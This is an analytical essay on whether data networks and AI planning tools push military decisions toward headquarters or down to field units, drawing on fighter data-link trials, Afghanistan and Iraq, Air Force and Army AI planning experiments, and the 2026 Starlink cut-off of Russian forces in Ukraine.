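- Intranets, which the researchers identified from the firms' dedicated data lines, went with 0.19 standard deviations less.
- Computer-aided design and manufacturing went with more control by workers over their own tasks and pace. Intranets pointed toward less, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

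These effects are modest, and they might arise because firms that already trusted their plant managers bought different software. To test this, the researchers used two factors that affect technology use but should have little to do with trust: a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German home of the software maker SAP, and the price of data lines in each country. The estimated effects were in the same direction and much larger. But the Walldorf test covered only 161 firms, and when the researchers used both factors together, only the result for planning software remained, and it was weak. The evidence for opposite effects is fairly good as a description of these firms but weaker as proof of cause.

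It is also difficult for theorists of network-centric warfare to explain, because they expected links between units to move decisions downward. If intranets had mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, plant managers should have gained autonomy, but they had less of it.

Military AI combines both kinds of tool. The shared data in Next Generation Command and Control lowers M for a captain, like the nurse's computer, and lowers d for a general, like the ambassador's telegraph. We can't tell from the factory results which effect will be stronger. But they suggest that whether "AI" centralizes armies is too broad a question, because the answer may differ between a planning tool on a tablet and a live feed to headquarters.

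The same split appears in forecasts about more powerful AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect it to favor headquarters. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI can turn more of this knowledge into data that a center can copy, and help the center use it. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, answers that knowledge which is hard to write down is often held at headquarters. With good AI, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without a franchise's head office, and a small command post might plan without a large staff. Both arguments seem right about what AI could do, but how much each matters in war depends partly on what soldiers know that sensors can't record.

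### What the model leaves out

An enemy chooses when to try to lower p by attacking the links. Links that work 90 percent of the time over a month may fail together during an assault, when the situation changes fastest and an old plan does the most harm. An average taken from exercises or quiet weeks could therefore make relying on headquarters look much safer than it is. Delegation needs links too, since companies that can't talk to their neighbors will coordinate worse, but the model leaves this out by keeping K fixed.

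It also covers only one company. If a hundred companies rely on the same mistaken picture, they may all make mistakes at once, which can do far more harm than a hundred separate mistakes of the same size.

Law and responsibility don't fit into the loss. A badly placed reserve and a strike on a school could be traded against each other in the model if someone assigned a number to each. Some decisions belong with a particular person because that person must answer for them, even if someone else would decide slightly better on average.

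Nobody has measured these quantities for a real army in a way that would settle the dispute. But the model and its gaps point to four factual questions on which evidence exists:

1. Does headquarters decide better with more data? The case for centralizing assumed that the error N stays at 5 when the delay falls from 19 minutes to one. If faster plans are worse plans, or if more data leaves commanders more confident without making them more accurate, much of the advantage disappears.
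2. What happens when links or central sites fail? This determines p and F. With F at 100, a change in p from 0.8 to 0.6 is enough to reverse the answer.
3. Do people catch errors that everyone shares? A human check at each level protects the force only if the people doing it have the time, the independent information and the inclination to disagree with the software.
4. Do senior commanders take over, and do juniors stop deciding? A general who can watch a company may be unable to resist directing it. If its commander then gets out of practice, M and F both rise, and the fallback that made central control look safe may no longer exist.

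## Whether headquarters decides better with more data

The first of these questions has been tested the longest, because the American military tried network-centric warfare in exercises in the 1990s and then in Afghanistan and Iraq. Better data clearly helped fighter pilots and helped generals keep track of their own troops. It was much less useful for finding hidden enemies, and front-line troops sometimes got no warning even of forces that were in the open.

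### Fighters with and without a data link

In the mid-1990s the US Air Force, at the request of Congress, compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot on screen what the other aircraft detect. The comparison covered more than 12,000 training sorties, in fights ranging from two against two to eight against sixteen. The opposing fighters had only voice radio, and their capability stayed the same throughout. By day, the F-15s without the link shot down 3.10 opponents for each loss, and those with it shot down 8.11. By night, the ratio rose from 3.62 to 9.40.

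Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues (2005), in RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study*, looked for the reason. Over a voice channel, a controller in a radar plane can pass on at most three aircraft positions every ten seconds, and a position more than ten seconds old is of little use in a fight between jets. Link 16 can carry up to 128 positions per second, one in each time slot. Pilots with the link could see the positions on a screen, while pilots with voice radio had to place each spoken report on a mental map and estimate where the aircraft had flown since, all while listening to the next report.

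The pilots used the time this saved to weigh more options and attack more often. A flight leader could send the wingman to attack instead of keeping him back to guard against surprise. Some pilots also set ambushes, in which one fighter chased an opponent toward others that had switched off their radars.

RAND had no measurements of what the pilots knew or how they decided, so it based its explanation on formal interviews with two pilots and conversations with four more. The Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski directed, sponsored the study and had an interest in the theory. But the kill ratios come from Air Force trials, and chance is unlikely to explain why they rose by a factor of about 2.6 both by day and by night.

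This trial is the strongest evidence that better data leads to better decisions, but the improved decisions were the pilots' own. Radar planes directed both groups of fighters, so the trial kept central control roughly constant and changed how much each pilot could see. Wingmen in particular went from gathering information to choosing targets. Supporters of delegation could cite the result at least as easily as supporters of deciding at headquarters.

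The evidence from land forces is harder to interpret. RAND also studied a May 2003 exercise by a Stryker brigade, a digitally networked infantry brigade with wheeled armored vehicles. According to Aviation Week's *SBCT exercise showed benefits of net-centric operation, RAND says*, the brigade had a significant information advantage and was more effective than a light infantry brigade without digital systems. But the brigades also had different vehicles and equipment, which could account for part of the difference. The F-15 trial avoided this problem by comparing aircraft of the same type with and without the link.

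### Hidden enemies in Afghanistan

Soldiers on the ground can hide more easily than aircraft in the sky. In October 2001, American special forces in Afghanistan could spot some Taliban positions from 8 to 10 kilometers away, because the fighters stood on ridgelines and made little effort to conceal themselves. The Taliban and their al Qaeda allies soon learned to hide. By December, al Qaeda fighters beside the highway south of Kandahar stayed hidden in culverts and burned-out vehicles until they opened fire.

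Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, was a harder test. After two months of planning, coalition troops flew into the Shah-i-Kot Valley expecting a three-day battle against a small, surprised force. According to *Anaconda*, an article on the planning failures, the enemy force was five to ten times larger than expected and already had heavy weapons aimed at the likely landing zones. Before the battle, the Americans had searched an area of about ten kilometers by ten with every available surveillance system, but found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions that the fighting revealed. Eight Americans died and more than fifty were wounded.

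Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the operation, said a year later that only about half of the intelligence had been right, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thought the more important mistake was misjudging the enemy's intent, which was to stand and fight.

Poor sensors were only part of the trouble. A Washington Monthly review of reporter Sean Naylor's book on the battle also lists turf wars and a deeply flawed command structure. *Anaconda* blames a planning process that brought the air forces in too late. A better-organized headquarters might have had more aircraft ready when the fighting began, but it would still have had to learn most of the enemy's positions from the troops under fire.

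The episode is a problem for the model of the company and its reserve, in which headquarters' error is small and fixed. A capable enemy tries to increase that error, and the enemy in Afghanistan learned how within weeks.

### Iraq in 2003

On the night of April 2, 2003, a battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone held Objective Peach, a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometers southwest of Baghdad. Marcone had been warned to expect one Iraqi brigade, based on an intercepted message. At three in the morning, three brigades attacked from three directions, with 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers, 25 to 30 tanks and 70 to 80 armored personnel carriers. Marcone had 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles.

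The Americans won easily. But MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) reports that Marcone had received no warning from any sensor or network, although massed armor is about the easiest kind of force to detect. The First Marine Division, on its own route to Baghdad, also found the enemy "by running into them", according to its report on the campaign.

American commanders in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the bandwidth of their predecessors in the 1991 Gulf War. Walter Perry, a RAND researcher who studied the campaign, described a "digital divide". Headquarters at division level and above saw enough of the battlefield for their needs, while front-line commanders all complained that they knew almost nothing.

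The relay antennas used to send images to the front had to stand still, and the army was moving too fast for that. In three cases, the enemy attacked American vehicles that had stopped to download intelligence. One brigade's computers locked up for ten to twelve hours at a time. Senior headquarters, by contrast, at some points received so much data that they had to stop accepting feeds.

Marcone didn't know whether anyone above him had seen the three brigades. Either the sensors or the analysts missed a large armored force, or headquarters knew about it but couldn't tell the one commander who needed to know. An order might have been more likely to reach him than an image, since a low-bandwidth satellite link still carried text messages, and commanders used it for basic instructions. But Marcone would have learned nothing new from an order to hold the bridge, and someone in the rear would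 have had to recognize the danger in a mass of data to send a more useful one.

*Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, a U.S. Army War College study by Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues, gives a more favorable account. They examined Marcone's corps and division, which led the Army's advance, interviewing more than fifty people and surveying 539 officers. They concluded that the new sensors, links and software had helped commanders decide faster, spread their units more widely and coordinate air and artillery strikes. The division commander directed four separate brigade fights at once, often while on the move.

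The theory originally predicted that a "robustly" networked force would be "dramatically" more effective. The study dropped both qualifiers because it could not measure them. It also had no similar force without a network for comparison, so it depended heavily on officers judging a campaign they had just won. Fewer than a third of those eligible answered the survey, and the Office of Force Transformation again sponsored the study.

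Cammons and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The Iraqis were largely inept and never tried to disrupt the American networks, and most of the advance crossed open ground. Commanders still had to make contact with the enemy to learn about it, and voice radio remained the main way to understand the situation at every level.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different kinds of data. The clearest success in Iraq was Blue Force Tracker, which broadcast the positions of at least 2,500 American vehicles. Garstka, a founder of network-centric warfare, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that commanders had never had such a picture on so large a scale. He estimated that information had improved ten to a hundred times. But he admitted that the enemy's locations were much less clear, partly because that data was on a different network.

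Networks improve a headquarters' knowledge of its own army first, because its own tanks can report their positions every few minutes and the enemy's don't. That knowledge helps most with the tasks that best suit central control, such as sharing out scarce missiles or keeping two brigades off the same road. It helps less with predicting what the enemy will do next, and those predictions failed at Anaconda and Objective Peach.

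### The critics and the replies

Some officers and scholars had doubted the theory from the start. T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, complained in *War Isn't A Rational Business* that Cebrowski and Garstka relied on studies of business. W. J. Holland, a retired admiral, warned that users had to understand how their systems generate what appears on the screen. Otherwise, he wrote in a passage quoted by AFCEA, the fog of war would return "in new and different forms".

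Thomas Barnett, then a professor at the Naval War College, argued in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 1999 that the theorists wrongly assumed a commander who receives data faster must also act faster. He imagined an American force that has blinded its enemy and then makes a series of rapid moves meant as signals. The enemy doesn't see them, so it doesn't respond. The Americans take the silence for defiance and escalate, and soon they are reacting mostly to their own moves. Barnett wanted commanders to spend the time they saved on observing and thinking, so that they could make one good decision instead of two poor ones.

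Barnett also distrusted the common operational picture, which he expected to become a reality "neither shared nor real". He thought senior officers would own it and be tempted to adjust it to fit their intent, while everyone else would pull in more and more data to stay oriented. He proposed giving each level of command only the information it needed. He did not oppose networks, and he considered their spread inevitable.

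The F-15 trials fit Barnett's advice fairly well, since the pilots used some of the time they saved to consider more options. The trials don't test his fear about escalation, because that fear concerns governments and high commands, and a pilot in a dogfight already knows the other side is hostile.

Milan Vego, also of the Naval War College, reviewed the record in Afghanistan and Iraq in *The NCW illusion* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007). He argued that networks had proved their worth only against weak and passive opponents. In the race to Baghdad, American units in contact with the enemy were sometimes 125 miles apart, a gap that a better army could have exploited. During the insurgency that followed, American forces had the best networks in the world, but Vego doubted that they had ever known so little about the purpose, strength and leadership of an enemy they were fighting.

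Vego is right that neither war tested the networks against a strong army. But the F-15 trials are a partial answer, because the opposing pilots fought back and sometimes had twice as many aircraft. His point about the insurgents is harder to answer, since more images of a city don't help much if the person planting the bomb looks like everyone else in the street.

Cebrowski answered criticism of the Iraq campaign by citing the air war, in which more than half of the strike sorties took off without assigned targets and received them in flight. Earlier air forces could not have done this on that scale. He conceded that some ground units had lacked information they needed, but thought this was normal in such a large operation.

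John Arquilla, of the Naval Postgraduate School, blamed the hierarchy. He said commanders in Iraq had tried to push large amounts of data up and down the old chain of command. He contrasted this with a night in Afghanistan in late 2001, when a pilot noticed faint lights in the mountains and reported them to a soldier who ran a web page for the special forces teams. A nearby team identified a Taliban convoy and radioed for a bomber. Within minutes a Navy plane had hit both ends of the convoy, and a gunship later destroyed the rest.

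Arquilla's story is a single anecdote about an event he didn't witness. It is also an odd argument for having headquarters decide, because the network worked that night by letting people in the field find one another and call in the strike themselves.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

By 2025, data no longer seemed to be the main shortage, and the Air Force wanted to know whether software could turn data into plans. It ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second and third experiments, six companies and an Air Force team built planning tools and compared the tools' performance with that of military staff.

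| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | Plan operations that combine air, space, cyber and other forces |
| People without AI | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48 percent of options viable |
| Software | 10 courses of action in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97 percent viable for the best tool |

The software in DASH-2 produced options about 400 times as fast as the people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that some of the plans would not have worked. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was that a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Such an error is easy to miss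 because the plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know both the weapon and the weather.

The official account sounds more positive. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as the people after only two weeks of development. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true if the people's plans also had errors.

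Generating plans this quickly shifts the work to whoever has to check them. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be wrong. An officer who took a minute to check each of just ten plans would need ten minutes, compared with sixteen for the old method, which is still an improvement but far less than a factor of 400.

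In DASH-3, almost every plan from the best tool was viable and the Air Force's team saw no hallucinations, which appears to answer this objection. But the comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because it sets the best tool's 97 percent against a typical human score of 48 percent. The published accounts don't give scores for the other tools or for the best human crew.

The people were also working outside their normal jobs. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that this was deliberate (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). Most of them knew air operations, but some problems involved protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant had two years of training and no experience in electronic warfare. The participants had an hour, worked under constant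 pressure, and used unclassified stand-ins for their normal data.

The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers. Under stress, the people forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best software did not. This seems to be the most useful finding for real headquarters, which also have to absorb unfamiliar material quickly. But the company that made the best tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text in a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing that as the data changed.

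Henley explains that the simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organizers announced events such as closed airfields and delays themselves. That leaves some doubt about whether the new tools would have avoided the error with the infrared weapon. The published accounts don't mention anyone jamming the links or feeding the tools false data. Evaluators judged whether the plans were viable, but the accounts don't describe an enemy who could respond to them. The F-15 trials were a tougher test in this respect because they counted who shot down whom.

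Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's description of how to produce an executable plan. If the other twelve take 40 minutes, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one reduces the total from 59 minutes to 41, still far above the ten-minute break-even in the earlier model. Other software may shorten the other steps, but Ohlund said that none of the tools in DASH-3 was ready for operational use.

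DASH therefore makes it more plausible that headquarters can plan much faster without planning worse. It doesn't show that headquarters decides better with more data, because every group in the experiment had the same amount of data. It also provides little evidence about where the decision should be made, since a small command post near the front could use the same tools.

### Army planning tools and staff games

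In July 2026, the Army tried its own planning tool, COA-GPT, at Fort Irwin in California during Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment. The Army Research Laboratory, which built the tool, wants to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. Leaders at several levels can mark up a shared map to show the AI what they want. Amar Marathe, who manages the program, says that communicating intent to machines across a scattered team is a major scientific hurdle.

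The U.S. Army's announcement, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), gives no planning times or error rates from the exercise. It describes COA-GPT as a research platform, and the laboratory still plans to study how such tools change staff work and the skills planners need. For now, COA-GPT shows what the Army hopes for, and DASH remains the better source of numbers.

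Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two games at the Army War College that went less smoothly. In one, in July 2025, a team planning a campaign in the Pacific asked for ideas from Donovan, a system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The plan it suggested looked sound but needed resources the team didn't have. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, but one of them still objected, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. The team had started from Donovan's plan, and their thinking stayed close to it even after they saw the flaw.

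In the other game, earlier that month, Army strategists in training considered how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the software raised the question of Taiwan, which the scenario hadn't mentioned, but the instructor did. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can only extend patterns in their data and cannot reason about an unprecedented situation.

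That conclusion is much too strong for the evidence. The students also missed Taiwan, which doesn't show that people are incapable of thinking of it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced it. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal and accept that the technology will improve. Their first game is more worrying than their second, because a better model could make its rare bad plans even more convincing.

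The games also suggest how more analysis can make a decision worse. At the War College, a plausible plan arrived before the team had formed its own view of the problem, whereas in DASH the software's options went to evaluators who knew what a valid plan looked like. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think before they consult the machine. That gives up some of the speed that made the machine attractive, but a headquarters could have some officers draft a plan without AI while others use it, and then compare the results.

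### Prediction and judgment

In a 2022 article on AI and war, Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction from judgment. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a tank, while judgment means deciding how much different outcomes matter. They expect machines to do best where the data are good and people can say clearly what they want, and they argue that better prediction makes human judgment more important.

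Suppose a staff puts the probability that a building holds an enemy command post at p. Otherwise, it holds families. Let B be the harm from leaving a real command post alone, and C the harm from striking the families. Striking does less expected harm only if

p > C/(B + C).

If a commander thinks C is four times as bad as B, p has to exceed 0.8. If another thinks it is nine times as bad, p has to exceed 0.9. With p at 0.85, the first commander would strike and the second would not, even though they have the same data and neither has made a mistake. (The law may forbid the strike whatever either of them thinks.)

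More data can often end this disagreement. If drone footage shows soldiers carrying radios in and p rises to 0.97, both would strike. If it shows children playing in the yard and p falls to 0.2, neither would. But if the enemy conceals the entrance and p stays at 0.85, somebody has to decide how bad a mistake would be, which sensors can't measure.

Most of the evidence in favor of more data concerns prediction. Link 16 showed pilots where the other aircraft were, and the best tool in DASH-3 identified which combinations of forces could carry out the mission. Choosing among the viable plans is a different problem. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that can approach from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for tankers and jammers. Software can estimate the chance of losing the bomber on each route, but how much risk is acceptable depends on what the target is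 worth.

A commander can give the software some of these values in advance, as the DASH briefing did by including the commander's intent, but nobody can foresee every question. In the War College exercise on the cyberattack, the students settled on a much less aggressive policy than the software first proposed. A better forecast of China's reaction might have made the two policies more similar, but the students would still have had to decide how much risk of war to accept.

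Headquarters is not always the best judge. Marcone's superiors knew better than he did how much the bridge mattered to the campaign, but he was better placed to judge how much his battalion could withstand. If the network had shown everyone the three Iraqi brigades an hour earlier, they could have stopped guessing about the size of the attack, but they would still have had to decide how many soldiers the bridge was worth.

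## What happens when links or central sites fail

During the Iraqi attack on Objective Peach, a slow satellite link could still carry text, but images did not reach Lieutenant Colonel Marcone's battalion. Command often fails only partially, as it did here, and what a unit can do next depends on what it has lost. The earlier model reduced the problem to p, the chance that the link works when a company needs it, and F, the loss when it doesn't. Both depend on the cause of the failure.

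| Cause | What the unit loses | What it still has | What restores the center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jamming | Radio or satellite links in one area | Its people and weapons, stored maps and orders, cables, and links the jammer doesn't reach | Moving, changing links or destroying the jammer |
| A supplier's decision | One service, possibly along the whole front | Anything that doesn't run on that service | A political or commercial deal, or a new supplier |
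| A destroyed headquarters or data center | The staff or computers behind the orders | Links to its neighbors and perhaps to another headquarters | A second site that takes over |
| An intrusion | The ability to trust what arrives | Links that work but may carry false data | Finding the intruder and checking the data |

Armies rarely publish how such failures harm them. The best evidence comes from February 2026, when an American company cut off internet access for much of the Russian army in Ukraine.

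### The Starlink cut-off

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has never officially been on sale in Russia, but Russian forces bought terminals through other countries and registered them in other people's names. In *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026), a Ukrainian drone operator says that during 2025 even infantrymen carried small terminals in their backpacks.

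The terminals let command posts guide small assault groups by live video, according to The Insider's *No connection*. Russian troops were trying to slip in small groups through a wide zone where both sides held scattered positions. A reconnaissance drone filmed the ground, and a terminal near the front sent the video to a command post. Officers watching it could direct the group from one position to the next and call in artillery or attack drones. This is an extreme form of detailed command, because the people with the best view of the fight were kilometers away from it.

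In late January, a Russian drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train and killed six people. Ukraine and SpaceX first made terminals stop working above 90 kilometers per hour to prevent their use on attack drones. Then SpaceX shut down every terminal in the area that was not on a Ukrainian list. Naber dates the shutdown to February 4, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Warsaw research center OSW, dates it to February 5.

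The cut-off is close to a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes one thing for one group but not for another. It was sudden and affected only one side. A Ukrainian reconnaissance operator told Naber that Russian artillery and mortar fire fell drastically the same day. A Russian war correspondent wrote that most command posts were "sitting without feeds". In a radio message that the Ukrainians intercepted, a Russian soldier said they had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left.

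The real substitutes were better than pigeons, but each had its own problems:

- Radios and field telephones carried voice. Many of the radios were Chinese civilian models that needed repeaters beyond 10 to 15 kilometers, and the Ukrainians could listen in.
- Chains of Wi-Fi antennas and mobile-phone modems could carry data forward from a connection in the rear. The antennas worked best in high places, where Ukrainian drones attacked them and the people installing them.
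- Russia's Yamal satellites offered internet access through large dishes that wind or snow could knock out of line. One pro-war channel complained that soldiers needed the internet to find the code that would connect them to it.
- Drone crews made more use of mesh networks, in which each device passes on the others' signals.

A Ukrainian expert told The Insider that the dishes also made company and battalion command posts easier to locate. Almost every trench had previously shared the same information, the expert said, but now only the upper levels would have full internet access. Kitachayev (2026), in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*, likewise reports that front-line units suffered most, because command centers had wired or fixed satellite connections. Infantry units ended up in an "information bubble", unaware of what was happening to their left and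 right.

The headquarters therefore survived but could no longer see the front, and the assault groups lost the people who had been guiding them. None of these accounts describes what the groups decided without that guidance. That would be the most useful evidence in the dispute over delegation, and perhaps only Russian officers have it.

### What the figures can support

Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on February 1 and no more than 200 on any day from February 2 to 8. The average for January and February was around 180 a day, so February 1 was unusually violent and the following week was close to normal. The number also fell two or three days before SpaceX shut down the unlisted terminals, so the shutdown can't explain the initial drop. The speed limit was already in force, but it mainly affected drones.

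The territorial figures fit the timing better. Ukrainian forces attacked in eastern Zaporizhzhia on February 8 and 9. They retook more than 200 square kilometers in less than a week, according to calculations based on data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A more cautious estimate is 49 square kilometers, in sectors south of Zaporizhzhia and north of Huliaipole. Some of the difference probably comes from how analysts count ground that neither side firmly holds. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, marked the recaptured areas as a gray zone.

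Ukraine had also moved large forces to this part of the front, which could explain some of the gains. Ukraine had asked for the cut-off, so its commanders may have timed their attack to take advantage of it. According to Sedlák (2026), in *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia's communications problems*, the first reports of new Ukrainian offensives came shortly before SpaceX acted.

Russia worsened its own communications at almost the same time. On February 10 its internet regulator began slowing down Telegram, a messaging app that many units used to send coordinates and drone video. CEPA, an American think tank, says the two decisions together partly blinded and silenced drone teams and assault groups. Many soldiers had been reaching Telegram through Starlink, however, and Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, reports that the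 authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone, so it is unclear how much the slowdown contributed.

The cut-off applied to the whole front, so comparing different parts of it helps a little. OSW reports that Russian troops advanced southeast of Sloviansk, captured the town of Shakhove and took more of Kostiantynivka that same week. Losing Starlink evidently did not stop the Russian offensive everywhere. It seems to have done the most harm where Ukrainian troops were ready to attack, as one would expect if an outage mainly slows a force's reaction to surprises.

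Moscow denied there was a problem. A deputy defense minister said the shutdown "did not affect the intensity and effectiveness" of Russia's drone troops, and the army's communications chief claimed that only individual units had used Starlink, mostly to mislead the enemy. Russian bloggers who support the war dismissed this as stale public relations. Their accounts are useful because they have contacts at the front and no wish to help Ukraine, although some also wanted to embarrass the Defense Ministry. The intercepted messages are harder to judge because a Ukrainian brigade chose which ones to play to reporters.

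The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the US military's European Command judged that the cut-off had left Russian capabilities "temporarily yet significantly degraded", according to *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), a quarterly report to the US Congress by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. Ukraine retook about 400 square kilometers over the quarter.

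The same report rates Russia's command system for January to March as almost certainly more effective than Ukraine's, "despite using a system that relies on centralized control". This makes it hard to see the episode as a defeat for centralization. The Russian system kept up pressure from assault teams along the whole front, while Ukrainian commanders adopted Western methods unevenly. The comparison is therefore between a centralized army and one only partly converted to delegation. The report also says command and control alone gives neither country a decisive advantage.

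### How long the damage lasted

Russia started replacing its links within days. An adviser to Ukraine's defense minister said that by February 9 Russia was sending large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. By the middle of the month Russian shelling had increased again, though mostly against positions Russia had mapped long before. Guns can hit known coordinates without live video, so the increase was weak evidence that Russia had recovered its ability to find new targets.

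Early forecasts put the recovery time at about three to six months. In April, Russia lost more territory than it gained for the first time since the summer of 2024. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026), the institute named Ukrainian counterattacks, the loss of Starlink and the Telegram restrictions as possible reasons. Mud also slows Russian advances every spring. A quarter after its first assessment, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reported that the DIA judged Russian forces to have "largely restored" their command and control by the end of June. That recovery therefore took at most about five months, though the DIA did not define "largely restored."

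In RUSI's *Russia's Most Dangerous Military Adaptation Is Recovery*, Roger McDermott suggests measuring "restoration tempo", the time a damaged system needs before it can support purposeful action again. The system counts as restored even if the replacement is much worse than the original. If a missile destroys a headquarters and a deputy elsewhere takes over by radio, the new orders may be slower and less well informed, but the force can still act on them. McDermott wants NATO to judge its attacks by how long the enemy goes without a function, because silencing a headquarters for 48 hours helps only if the attacker acts during that time.

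By this measure Russia did fairly well for a war in its fifth year. The same recovery would have been far too slow in the Iran war, where American commanders claimed success in under forty days. An army can't count on having time to buy and distribute new terminals.

Russia is also building its own version of Starlink, called Rassvet. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia already uses it for military communications (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). The agency has also found Rassvet equipment in a strike drone (Defense Express, *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations*). But in November it said that none of Rassvet's 30 satellites had reached its planned orbit (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia's Starlink rival falls short*). Russia has since launched a third batch (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia puts a third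 batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*).

### Depending on someone else's decision

Ukraine relies on SpaceX even more than Russia did. It had about 200,000 Starlink terminals by late 2025, and the service is its army's main tool for communication and command. The Insider reports that in the fall of 2022 Musk personally ordered a Starlink shutdown during the Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region. According to sources cited by Reuters, he feared that too much Ukrainian success would provoke a Russian nuclear response. He also denied service to naval drones near Crimea that were reportedly on their way to attack Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Technical failures disrupted Ukrainian operations again in the summer of 2025. The Insider doesn't measure the harm these outages caused.

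On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection above 160 kilometers per hour, and several operations failed. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometers per hour the next day, then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Pilots use these connections to steer interceptors into Russian jet-powered drones and hit depots and headquarters up to 125 miles behind the front.

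*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day of the disruption were 71 percent below the previous month's average, based on figures from Oko Gora, an open-source project. One commander said his unit lost more than a million dollars' worth of drones in the first night. A fall this large on the day of the disruption is hard to attribute to chance, though other factors, such as weather, could have contributed, and the count may have missed some hits if drones couldn't send back their video.

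Sources still disagree about who imposed the limit. Reuters reported that the White House had told the Pentagon to restrict the service, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). The White House called it a "technical malfunction". Kuragina writes that the limits ended on October 24 and that President Zelensky announced on November 12 that the limits had returned. In *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, two soldiers told Cook (2026) that the limits were in place in mid-November, while Zelensky said SpaceX denied there were any.

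This case complicates the usual argument that delegation protects an army against the loss of its central command. A Ukrainian drone pilot may choose the target and the moment of attack without asking a general, but can't fly the drone there without a satellite service that neither of them controls. That service was the single point of failure, and it was in the United States. Small Wars Journal (2026) concludes that shareholders and policymakers shape access to commercial satellites as much as the technology does.

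The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic revealed a similar dependence by showing how hard it would be to replace Claude inside Maven, although the episode did not involve a failure in combat. If Claude had suddenly become unavailable, analysts could no longer have questioned the system in ordinary English, but they would presumably have kept the map and the detections, which come from other software. A language model should also be much easier to replace than a satellite network, because a buyer can test several models in advance and design its software to accept any of them. Kuragina estimates that Ukraine would need years to build its own constellation.

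### The US Army's jamming tests

The US Army is trying to find such weaknesses in its Next Generation Command and Control before using it in a war. Real jamming is hard to use in training because it can disrupt civilian phones and satellites. For the Ivy Mass exercise in April and May 2026, engineers therefore connected small boxes to the cables of the 4th Infantry Division's vehicles. According to *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026), each box imitated the effects of jamming on satellite and mobile-phone links without transmitting a signal.

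When a screen froze, soldiers had to work out whether the cause was a broken cable, a failed computer or an enemy attack. Then they went through their PACE plan, which lists their primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. They also learned that destroying the nearest jammer doesn't necessarily end the jamming, since others farther away may continue at lower strength.

Reports about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. This suggests that earlier exercises had hardly tested the problem, which is worrying. But this is a count of reports, so it partly reflects how often the engineers pressed the button. We can't tell from it how many units got a message through, how long that took or whether they completed their missions.

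An earlier exercise, Ivy Sting 4, tested more directly what a unit can do by itself. A cavalry squadron lost its connection to the division's cloud and had to find a simulated jammer without a satellite feed and destroy it with mortars. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, said the squadron could still track its own units and carry out its tasks, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype*. When the link returned, data flowed "seamlessly" between the squadron and the division again. This evidence is one commander's description of one trial.

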